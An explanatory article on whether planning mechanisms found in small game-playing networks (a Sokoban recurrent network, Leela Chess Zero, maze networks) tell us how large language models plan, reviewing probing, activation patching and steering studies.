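# Do planning mechanisms found in small game-playing networks predict how frontier language models plan?

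## What planning inside a network means, and what it would take to transfer a finding

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are called activations. Researchers can record activations, look for patterns in them, and change them to see what happens. They have used these methods to find internal plans in small game networks, each of which learned one game or puzzle, such as Sokoban, chess or mazes. It is not yet known whether those findings apply in any way to large language models, the far bigger networks that learn from text and run chatbots.

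A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but it can hold a plan that never appears in its text. At each position it computes thousands of numbers and writes out only the chosen token, but the computation for later tokens can use those numbers. A rhyme word computed at the end of one line of verse can therefore shape the whole next line before that word is written. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term "latent planning" for internal representations of future outputs that shape what the model generates and that behavioural tests alone cannot reveal.

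*What's the plan?* (2026) gives a familiar example. When a user hints at a wrong answer, models often write a chain of reasoning that ends at that answer, so the answer must have been available before the reasoning began. This suggests planning but doesn't establish it, because a model can look up the hinted answer in the prompt at every step and may not need to store it. Telling a stored plan from repeated lookup requires examining the network's internals.

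### Why researchers start with games

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) explains that the game is a common benchmark for planning because early mistakes have permanent consequences that appear later.

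The board shows the whole state of the game, and each move has one fixed result. Researchers can also find the right answer. A standard path-finding algorithm gives the shortest way through a maze, and in Sokoban a researcher can let the network finish the level and then record what it did on every square. Researchers can't do this for a poem because it has no correct next line.

The networks also differ in size. The one that Bush and colleagues studied has three layers, each with 32 numbers for each of 64 squares, so its main memory holds 6,144 numbers, few enough for a researcher to go through them all. Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, has about two billion parameters and is still tiny by current standards. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) calculated how many tests it would take to check every candidate component of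 that model on one prompt of 100 tokens. Multiplying 26 layers by roughly 16,000 components per layer and 100 tokens gives about 42 million tests (the paper prints 4.2 million, which looks like a slip). They therefore had to filter the components before testing them.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued for finding patterns in the simplest models and then looking for them in larger ones. Their main example was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue patterns from earlier in its prompt. They found it in models with only two layers and expected it to remain at least partly relevant in much larger ones. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because their small models were transformers that predicted text, just like the large ones. The Sokoban network is recurrent, learned from rewards, and has never processed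 text. If one of its mechanisms does not appear in a language model, the cause could be size, architecture, training or task, and we could not tell which from a single comparison.

### The tools

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Elhage and colleagues describe it as the sum of the token's initial encoding and the output of every layer so far. Layers read from the stream and add to it, but the stream itself does no processing. What one layer adds stays there unless another removes it. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one layer could add "Texas" to the stream, and a later layer could read it and add "Austin".

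*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this two-step route alongside a more direct shortcut. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a production model, meaning that its developer, Anthropic, serves it to the public. To see the two-step route, the researchers needed features, which are directions in the activations that tend to be active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers study features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They find features with auxiliary networks such as transcoders, and map how features influence one another in attribution graphs.

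Steering means adding or subtracting a feature, or any other chosen direction, to change what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the intermediate step. In some of their other swaps, where the injected place was not a US state, the researchers had to steer more strongly. A result that needs stronger steering is weaker evidence of what the model does without steering.

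A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a given fact from a network's activations, without changing them. Bush and colleagues trained one to take the activations at a single Sokoban square and predict which way the network would next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. The probe had just 160 parameters, too few to solve Sokoban by itself. Probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the prediction came from something the network had computed.

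In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models pairs of story openings, each leading the model to introduce a different animal. They copied the activations at the last token of one opening into the model's run on the other. If the animal changes to match, the copied activations encoded the choice of animal.

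### Two standards of evidence

On the weaker standard, a model plans if someone can decode its future output from its present activations. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Future Lens*, that this is often possible, though they did not call it planning. From a single internal state of GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, they could predict later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at some layers.

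In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. They used the probes to predict properties of the coming response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, and whether the model would be right. Their criterion for planning was: "If probing yields non-trivial predictions, we conclude that the LLM exhibits response planning."

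Probes take little compute, work on any model whose activations can be inspected, and can detect broad properties, such as length, that have no single word to intervene on. Prediction is enough for someone who only wants advance warning of what a model will write.

Checking whether a probe can predict a model's future tokens is far too easy a test of planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the model only has to add two each time, which requires no planning. Probes also pick up information that the network never uses.

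Their stricter standard requires the same internal representation to meet two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens further on. The second is backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. For example, a model has to write "an" before "accountant". If the "accountant" representation causes the model to write "an", the second condition holds.

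The second condition rules out cases where a model only looks up a word early. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" is already active at the word "Texas", and removing it stops the model from writing "Austin". That is forward planning. But the next word is "is", which the model can predict without knowing the capital of Texas. The "Austin" representation does not cause the "is", so the model looked up "Austin" early but did not arrange its sentence around it.

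Hanna and Ameisen's animal-story task lets us compare the two standards because they adapted it from Dong and colleagues. A probe on Llama-3 8B, one of the models in Dong and colleagues' study, predicted the upcoming animal well, with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. But patching switched the output to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested this way, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all.

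That is strong evidence that what the probes read had little causal effect at that position, but weaker evidence that the models had no plan anywhere. The patch replaced only one token position and left the original story opening in the prompt, so the model could have taken the animal from there. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might encode the choice and that an experimenter would have to change them all.

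They also argue that the continuations were too generic to suggest planning. One model wrote of a "small, curious fox", for example, and those adjectives fit many animals. This argument is less convincing, because a writer who had already settled on a fox might well use the same two adjectives. When a word suits almost any context, a writer can commit to it without changing the wording that leads up to it. The strict standard will miss such commitments, because the backward condition can only reveal those that affect the earlier wording.

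Nainani and colleagues proposed a test slightly weaker than the strict one. They look for a feature that encodes a future token, the target, and subtract that feature at an earlier position. They count the model as planning only if the subtraction changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and makes the target disappear. They don't check whether the original words in between suited the target better than their replacements do. Clumsy steering could therefore produce the same three changes by disrupting the model. To guard against this, they label cases where steering yields nonsense "can't say". They apply the same label where the target already appears in the prompt, which deals with the lookup problem in the hinted-answer example.

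### A plan is not a search

Search means generating several candidate plans, evaluating them and choosing among them. Saying that a network searches is a much stronger claim than saying that it has a plan. A commuter who follows the same route every morning has a plan, even though she compares no alternatives and may never have done so.

In research on games, the definition of planning already requires something close to search. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) shows how this can work in a Sokoban network whose weights researchers have interpreted directly. The network starts short path segments at the boxes, the agent and the targets, and extends them from both ends. When a segment runs into an obstacle, a negative signal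 travels back along the path and prunes it. If segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions requires the model to consider alternatives or evaluate them, so a language model could satisfy both with a single word that it retrieved in one step. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku can have two candidate words active at once, but even that would not be search unless the model compared where each word leads. So a paper that reports planning in Sokoban and one that reports planning in a language model often use the same word for different claims.

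### What could carry over

There is no agreed list of what might transfer from a small network to a large one. The four candidates considered here are the method of study, the form in which networks store plans, the algorithm that builds those plans, and a prediction about behaviour. A finding can transfer in some of these respects but not others. This division is editorial and does not come from the papers above.

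Of the four, the method has the fewest requirements for transfer. Bush and colleagues probed for concepts that a planner would need, observed the plan forming, and then altered it to see whether behaviour changed accordingly. None of these steps is specific to Sokoban. The method transfers if it can separate representations that drive a language model's output from those that merely correlate with it, and if altering randomly chosen features does not have the same effect. By that measure the animal experiment succeeded, even though it found no plan. A growing number of results that nobody can interpret either way would count against the method. This is a real risk because the Sokoban researchers could guess from the grid which concepts to probe for, and researchers have no similar guide in a page of text.

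A more substantial claim is that both networks store plans in the same form. In the Sokoban network, each piece of the plan is stored at the square it concerns, and a linear probe can read it from that square alone. The counterpart in a language model would be a direction for the later word at one identifiable token position, a planning site, where changing the representation changes what the model goes on to write. Plans that are spread across many positions, or that only a complicated probe can recover, would count against the claim. A matching location would be stronger evidence for it than a matching linear code, because researchers have found linear representations of many concepts in many kinds of networks, so a linear code for plans in both is roughly what we would expect even if the two had nothing else in common.

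Claiming that the algorithm transfers should require strong evidence. Evidence for transfer would be a language model in which researchers can trace partial plans growing from both the starting point and the goal, bad plans weakening, and competing plans suppressing each other. Evidence against it would be a different route to the same output, such as direct retrieval of a rhyming word. Hanna and Ameisen found piecemeal abilities in the Qwen-3 family of language models, with different mechanisms for different tasks. If a model doesn't reuse its own planning circuit across tasks, it would be surprising to find Sokoban's in it. But they also note that the circuits for two-step questions like the one about Dallas look similar in Gemma-2-2B and the vastly larger Claude, so mechanisms can stay similar across a big change in scale, at least between language models.

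The last candidate for transfer is a prediction about behaviour, which doesn't require the two networks to share any machinery. Someone uses what they learned from the small network to forecast how a large one will act in a situation nobody has tried. The forecast must come before the experiment, and it must be one that a person who had never heard of the small network would not have made anyway. For example, Bush and colleagues found that their network's internal plans emerged in training at about the same time as its ability to benefit from extra computation before it moves. One might forecast the same link in language models. But language models can spend extra computation on writing out their reasoning, which helps for reasons unrelated to internal plans. Only an experiment that gave a model more computation without more text would fairly test the forecast.

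## A recurrent network that plays Sokoban

The Sokoban levels in this research are small. The player moves inside an 8-by-8 area with four boxes and four targets, and half of the training levels take 30 moves or fewer. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every level.

Much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from pushes that the player can't undo. In one level that Bush and colleagues built, the shortest route for a box ran down into a corridor. Pushing the box in would block the corridor, and the player could then no longer get behind the box to push it further or reach another box and target on the far side. The push looks like progress, and to see that it loses the level, the player has to work out where they and the boxes need to be several moves later.

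### The network and its training

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer, which means it keeps a memory from one moment to the next. This memory is a grid, and each layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers from that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights for every square. Information therefore spreads one square at a time, except for board-wide averages and maxima, which the network sends to every square.

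The main version, DRC(3,3), has three of these layers and runs them all three times, called ticks, before every move. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so each move uses nine layers of computation in sequence. The memory carries over to the next move. A final block of ordinary layers converts the result into up, down, left or right. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, count 1,285,125 parameters in their copy.

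The network's training is model-free. It plays levels, and training adjusts its weights to increase reward, without a simulator for predicting the next board or a search procedure like those in chess programs. In the 2024 set-up, each move loses 0.1 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, pushing it off loses 1, and finishing the level earns 10. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for two billion moves. Bush and colleagues trained their own version for 250 million, so the two teams' results come from separate networks, although the teams share one author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

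### Reading and changing the plan

Besides the direction in which a box will next leave each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the side from which the player will next step onto it, or "never" if the player won't. When the decoded box directions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows for the player's path contain more mistakes, mostly on stretches where the player isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the box routes first and fits the player's path around them.

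The arrows change from tick to tick. In the corridor level, they ran straight down the corridor on the first tick, then shifted over the following ticks to a longer route that avoided it. In other levels, two boxes started with routes to the same target, and then one switched to a different target. When the researchers removed the player from the board, the network still produced routes from boxes to targets, though in some cases the routes disappeared after many steps, which remains unexplained.

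Bush and colleagues picked these examples from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it. They also ran a test averaged over 1,000 levels, which is firmer evidence. They held the player still for five moves, giving the network 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as those ticks passed.

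To test whether the plan drives behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" direction to the memory at squares on the short route, and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the player, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random directions of similar size.

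| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The third layer gives the clearest result for boxes, with a gap of more than 76 points, compared with only 25 points in the first layer. Random directions also worked surprisingly well on the player's route. Their results had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across random sets, so some of them must have worked often. This is likely because any large disturbance on the short route can be enough to divert the player. The trained directions still worked better than random ones in every layer.

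In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test. They used the hard levels of Boxoban, a public collection of Sokoban puzzles, and tried to redirect a push at any moment of play. Their box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 0.86 and predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited the network's memory to favour a different direction, its action changed to match in 49.3% of cases.

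Many of the requested pushes would have jammed the box against a wall, and the network tended not to make them. The researchers therefore added a "best-case" score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without creating an obvious dead end. That score was 82.5%, which is generous because it allows three chances. The lower figure counts avoiding a bad push as a failure, so the plan's true influence probably lies between the two.

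Their probe for the player's direction had little effect (7.1% on average and 20.7% at best), compared with more than 90% in Bush and colleagues' levels. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests differ. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the player had to walk to a distant group of boxes, and the only choice was which way to go. Follow-up work on the 2024 network found that the plan for the player matters only when the player isn't pushing a box. During a push, the plan for the box determines the move, so a test that mixes both situations understates the effect of the plan for the player.

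### What extra thinking time does

In a thinking step, researchers show the network the same board again and discard the move it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, and they plotted the effect on Boxoban's medium-difficulty validation levels. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate fell slightly. Their 2025 paper repeats the 4.7% figure but attributes it to feeding in the first observation ten times. Six steps is more likely to be correct, because the 2024 paper describes the experiment.

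During those steps, the decoded plan grows longer and more accurate. The benefit is clearest in levels that the network solves with six thinking steps but fails with none. Without thinking steps, it puts the first box on a target about four moves too early, which can make the level unsolvable.

The trained network also gains extra time to compute by moving in loops. At the start of some levels, the player walks in a small loop and returns to where it began without touching a box, although every move loses points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five moves. On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a loop began (an F1 score of 0.51, against 0.68 at comparable moments without a loop) and improved faster than usual during the loop. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps at the start of a level removed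 about three quarters of the early loops.

The researchers then retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made the penalty, the more often the network stood still, while the total time in loops and pauses stayed about the same. If the loops had been navigation mistakes, pauses would not have replaced them. Some probably are mistakes, since a quarter of the early loops remained even with the forced thinking time.

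### How a path grows, is blocked and is chosen

Probes can show that a plan exists and that it improves, but they can't show how the network builds it. For that, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, examined the weights of the 2024 network. (Their paper is the current version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.)

Each layer of the network stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers viewed across the whole board, so it forms a map. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand and found that 59 carry parts of the plan. They call these path channels. Twenty of these track boxes, ten track the player, and 29 mix several directions. For instance, a "box down" channel is active on the squares from which the network will later push a box down.

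Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan for one box to cross a square to the right and for another to cross the same square downwards later. The network holds the second direction in a long-term channel until the first push is over, then transfers it to a short-term one.

The plan develops through kernels, which are small grids of weights that the network applies in the same way at every square:

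1. Kernels that read the board start the path segments, which point away from a box and into a target.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each segment by one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Linear kernels continue in the same direction. Turn kernels pass the activity to a channel for a different direction, and because their weights are smaller, paths run straight until something stops them.
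3. Walls, targets and boxes add negative values that stop the path from growing through them. The same extension kernels carry these values back along the path, so a dead end weakens the squares that lead to it.
4. Where two short-term directions compete on one square, each reduces the other in proportion to its own strength.

Other channels then turn the box's route into a route for the player, who has to stand behind the box to push it. These channels also pick out the next move.

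### A small level by hand

This example uses a five-by-five room with a wall around it. P is the player, B the box, T the target, and each # is a block of wall.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
1    P  .  .  .  .
2    .  B  .  .  .
3    .  .  #  .  .
4    .  #  .  T  .
5    .  .  .  .  .
```

The box on b2 has to reach d4, two squares down and two to the right. Pushing it down first would trap it on b3, where there are walls below it and to its right. To push it up or left from there, the player would have to stand inside one of those walls.

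The network starts with "down" and "right" on b2, because both lead towards the target. It also works back from the target, putting "down" on d3 because a box could arrive from above. Suppose it also puts a tentative "right" on c4, for a box arriving from the left. No box can arrive that way in this room, because the player would have to stand inside the wall on b4 to push it right from c4.

Each segment now grows by one square. "Down" spreads from b2 to b3, and "right" spreads from b2 to c2. The "down" segment at the target's end spreads back from d3 to d2, while the segment on c4 runs back into the wall on b4 and stops. The upper route is already complete, because two pushes to the right bring the box to d2, where a "down" segment leads to the target.

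On the lower route, the "down" on b3 points into the wall. The wall's negative value spreads back to b3 and then to b2, where it weakens "down". Suppose "down" on b2 falls from 1 to 0.5 while "right" stays at 1.

The two directions on b2 then compete. In a simplified rule with invented weights, each round changes "down" to twice its value minus the value of "right", and "right" to 1.8 times its value minus the value of "down". After one round, "down" is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 and "right" is 1.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.3. After two rounds, the values are −1.3 and 2.34, so the box goes right.

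Without the wall on b4, both routes work and both directions start at 1. The first round gives 1.0 for "down" and 0.8 for "right", the second 1.2 and 0.44, and the third 1.96 and −0.41. "Down" wins only because its weight on itself is slightly larger. The real network breaks ties the same way, and "down" has the larger weight there too.

The real process is more complicated. The first kernels cover nine by nine squares, so in a room this small they would mark most of both routes at the first tick. The network also squashes its values to keep them within limits.

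Taufeeque and colleagues tested the main steps separately. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In a larger level with a dead end, they turned the negative values at the wall into positive ones, and the network planned a route through the wall. When they repeated the second test on cases from 512 levels, the change stopped a path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where paths also fade for other reasons, such as suppression by a competing direction.

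They also used their account of the mechanism to repair a failure. The network can't solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15, because the activity representing a path fades as the path gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. On a 40-by-40 level, a factor of 1.4 was too much, and the plan got stuck in a loop. The successful repair is stronger evidence for the account than a plausible channel label, because a wrong explanation of why the paths faded would have been unlikely to suggest a fix that worked.

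### Plan or search?

Bush and colleagues liken the process to a parallel, bidirectional search, in which several routes grow at a time from both ends and better routes replace bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues were much more cautious in 2024. They considered the evidence for a plan strong but the evidence for search very limited, and they reported with low confidence that explicit search was absent.

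Their definition of search allowed the competing plans to be partial. They saw the decoded plan change during play, but even under this definition they found no two plans present at once and nothing that compared plans. A probe recovered the network's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares still to be walked, but they could not find separate values for separate plans. The thinking time a level needed also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

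The 2025 work found kernels in the weights that extend paths from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had inferred without analyzing the weights. It also found that two routes for the same box can be active together and that the network has a mechanism for choosing between them, which were two of the things missing from the 2024 evidence. The poor match with A* also looks less important now, because A* examines positions one after another while the network extends many paths in a single tick.

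It remains unclear whether the network evaluates outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues now treat the strength of a path as an analogue of a value, since obstacles lower it and the network follows the strongest path. But this "value" is a poor measure of how good a route is. The researchers set the network's memory to contain two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one, although every move lowers the score. It normally finds short routes because they connect first.

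A classical search also simulates whole future boards, whereas this network handles each box separately. So by the 2024 definition the network does generate and select, but its evaluation does little more than check whether a route connects. It is fair to call this a search for workable routes, but no one has shown that it searches for the best plan.

### What remains unexplained

Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these affect moves only through the short-term path channels, but they also report that some of them matter at times and seem to be used on harder levels. In one experiment, wiping the long-term memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping that of the other 37, which include the unlabelled ones, cut it by 10.5%. Doing the same to 37 random path channels cut it by 41.3%, so group size doesn't explain the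 difference.

Labelling a channel also doesn't fully explain its activity. The researchers tried to reconstruct each channel's activity from the contents of the board and the network's later moves. The correlation was 66.4% for box channels and 50.8% for player channels, compared with 40.2% for unlabelled channels. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds because their simple reconstruction could not represent information such as a rejected route or a path that is still growing.

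The researchers can't yet explain some of the network's behaviour. It sometimes saves steps by moving one box part of the way, switching to a second and then returning to the first, but they don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change its choice of plan for no apparent reason.

Four more copies of DRC(3,3), trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run. It may still depend on the architecture, because a network that updates every square from its neighbours with shared weights is well suited to growing paths square by square. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, an image-recognition architecture that has no memory between moves and so must compute its plan afresh each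 time. A probe could read a box plan from it almost as well as from the DRC. The 2025 analysis of the weights covered only the DRC, so it is not known whether the ResNet builds its plan the same way.

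## Chess and maze networks

The Sokoban network stores its plan in memory that persists between moves. Researchers have also studied the internals of networks with quite different designs: one that plays chess, one that navigates mazes shown as images, and two that solve mazes written as text. The information they changed in their experiments differed between networks and was not always a plan.

Goals, maps and plans are easy to tell apart in a maze. Suppose a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. Its goal is the cheese's position, its map records which squares connect, and its plan is the series of steps it will take. A researcher who could edit these one at a time would see different effects. Changing the goal would send the mouse somewhere else. Changing the map would leave the destination the same but could send the mouse into a wall where the map shows a gap. Changing the plan would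 change the steps even though the cheese and the walls hadn't moved.

A network can represent a goal and a map without having a plan, just as a driver can know her destination and follow the signposts at each junction without working out the route.

### A chess network that chooses in one pass

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that normally combines a search, which tries out moves on a simulated board, with a neural network that suggests which moves to try. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and studied only the policy network, the part that gives each legal move a probability. It computes these probabilities in a single forward pass, running each layer once. Even without search, the network plays far better than most amateurs.

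The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token with its own residual stream, and its attention heads copy information between squares. This makes Leela much closer in architecture to a language model than the Sokoban network is.

Leela still differs from a typical language model in two ways. Information can flow between any two squares in Leela, but only from earlier tokens to later ones in a language model. A language model can also reuse what it computed at earlier tokens, while Leela outputs one move and then processes the next board from scratch.

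Leela's developers trained it to match how often a search, guided by an earlier network, had tried each move. Because the search tried out many lines of play, learning to look ahead would help Leela reproduce its results in one pass. But Leela could also do well by learning to recognise the kinds of position in which a certain move tends to win, and much of the debate about Leela is over whether researchers can distinguish these two possibilities.

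### Choosing the positions

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the opponent's reply is the second move and the player's next turn is the third. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning line of at least three moves.

They then used a much weaker chess network, with only 390,000 parameters, to filter out puzzles that simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve. They discarded a puzzle if this network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's winning moves. They kept a remaining puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50% probability and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

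Activation patching also required a second version of each board with one small difference, such as an added pawn. The researchers generated many such changes and chose ones that made Leela stop favoring the winning move but barely affected the weaker network's output. Such a change should mainly affect a network that calculates later moves in the line.

### A knight sacrifice, square by square

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The altered board differs from the original at h6, which is in the same column as h4, so the change plausibly decides whether the rook's attack works.

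The researchers ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. In an early layer, the replacement had the largest effect at h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers, it had the largest effect at h4, where the rook does not arrive until the third move. In the late layers, it had the largest effect at g6, the target of the move Leela is about to make.

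The same sequence held on average across the dataset. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all other moves. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. They compared this with the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the changed square and the first move's target. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%, even though picking the largest of 61 effects each time favours the other squares.

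### How information about the third move reaches the first

If a later move affects the choice of the first, the network has to carry information between the two moves' squares. When the researchers patched Leela's 360 attention heads one at a time, a head in layer 12 called L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. In the knight puzzle, it would copy information from h4 to g6.

To test this, they set one number in the head to zero, cutting only the link from the third move's target square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, cutting the single link lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so other routes must exist.

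Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do after it has moved. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook will land on a square on the third move, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from there. The researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the matching piece, but kept the link to that piece's starting square. In puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

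This control is stronger evidence than the size of the effect. In Leela's input, the piece has not yet moved to that square. The heads for that type of piece matter there and the others hardly do, probably because the network represents the piece as having already arrived.

The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move. It compares the activations at the first move's target square with those at each square of the board and picks the square with the highest score. The score for square *y* given the first target *t* is (*U h*<sub>y</sub>) · (*V h*<sub>t</sub>) + *c*, where *h* is the activations at a square and *U*, *V* and *c* are learned. A second probe of the same form finds the square that the piece comes from. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. *U* and *V* together have about 49,000 parameters,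 far more than the 160 in the Sokoban probe, so the random copy is an essential check that the probe does not solve the puzzles by itself.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A seven-move sequence has four moves by the player and three replies by the opponent. Patching the fifth move's square has a clear effect in many kinds of puzzle, but patching the seventh's has only a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move does only slightly better than one on a random network. The seventh move therefore appears to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

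The results also depend on the pattern of squares in the line. Cruz numbers the squares in the order pieces first land on them. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. The fifth move's square matters a great deal in 11223 puzzles, where the player gives up two pieces in a row, but hardly matters in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. L12H12 is most important in 112 puzzles, and no single head stands out when all three moves go to different squares. Another head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines that don't end in checkmate. Leela seems to have several mechanisms for different tactical situations rather than one general look-ahead mechanism.

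Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and each move had a clear continuation. He also required the important squares to be distinct and excluded checkmates. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

In these positions, patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is good evidence that both lines influence the choice, but weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one candidate's probability raises the other's. The network could follow each line separately, with neither affecting the other until the final scores are converted to probabilities. This fits Cruz's observation that, where both lines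 involved a sacrifice, the head L12H12 carried information back within each line but not between them.

Two lines and a choice between them are part of a search. A search also involves evaluating the lines, and the experiments don't establish that the network scores each one by how well it turns out. The groups of puzzles that Cruz plotted were also small, with 36 to 111 in each.

### Puzzles that the network gets wrong

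Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves. One objection is that if researchers select hard positions with one winning line that the network finds, signs of that line may appear in the network for reasons other than planning.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) repeats the tests on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong. It uses the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In each puzzle, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

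In one puzzle, the winning move was a rook sacrifice. Its probability reached 88% at layer 10 but fell to 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move had 40%. The sacrifice ended up with the lower probability even though another part of the same network estimated that it gave a 97.9% chance of winning.

The network still showed signs of look-ahead on puzzles it failed. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect, and probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The researchers also tested the link in L12H12 on failed puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting that link alone displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. These signals therefore can't result from the network solving the puzzle.

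This doesn't fully remove the selection problem, because the failed puzzles went through a similar difficulty filter and the right move had to appear at some point. These results also don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, and Jenner and colleagues never claimed that it does so in every position. Their puzzles contain unusually many sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17%, so the headline numbers mostly reflect sacrifices.

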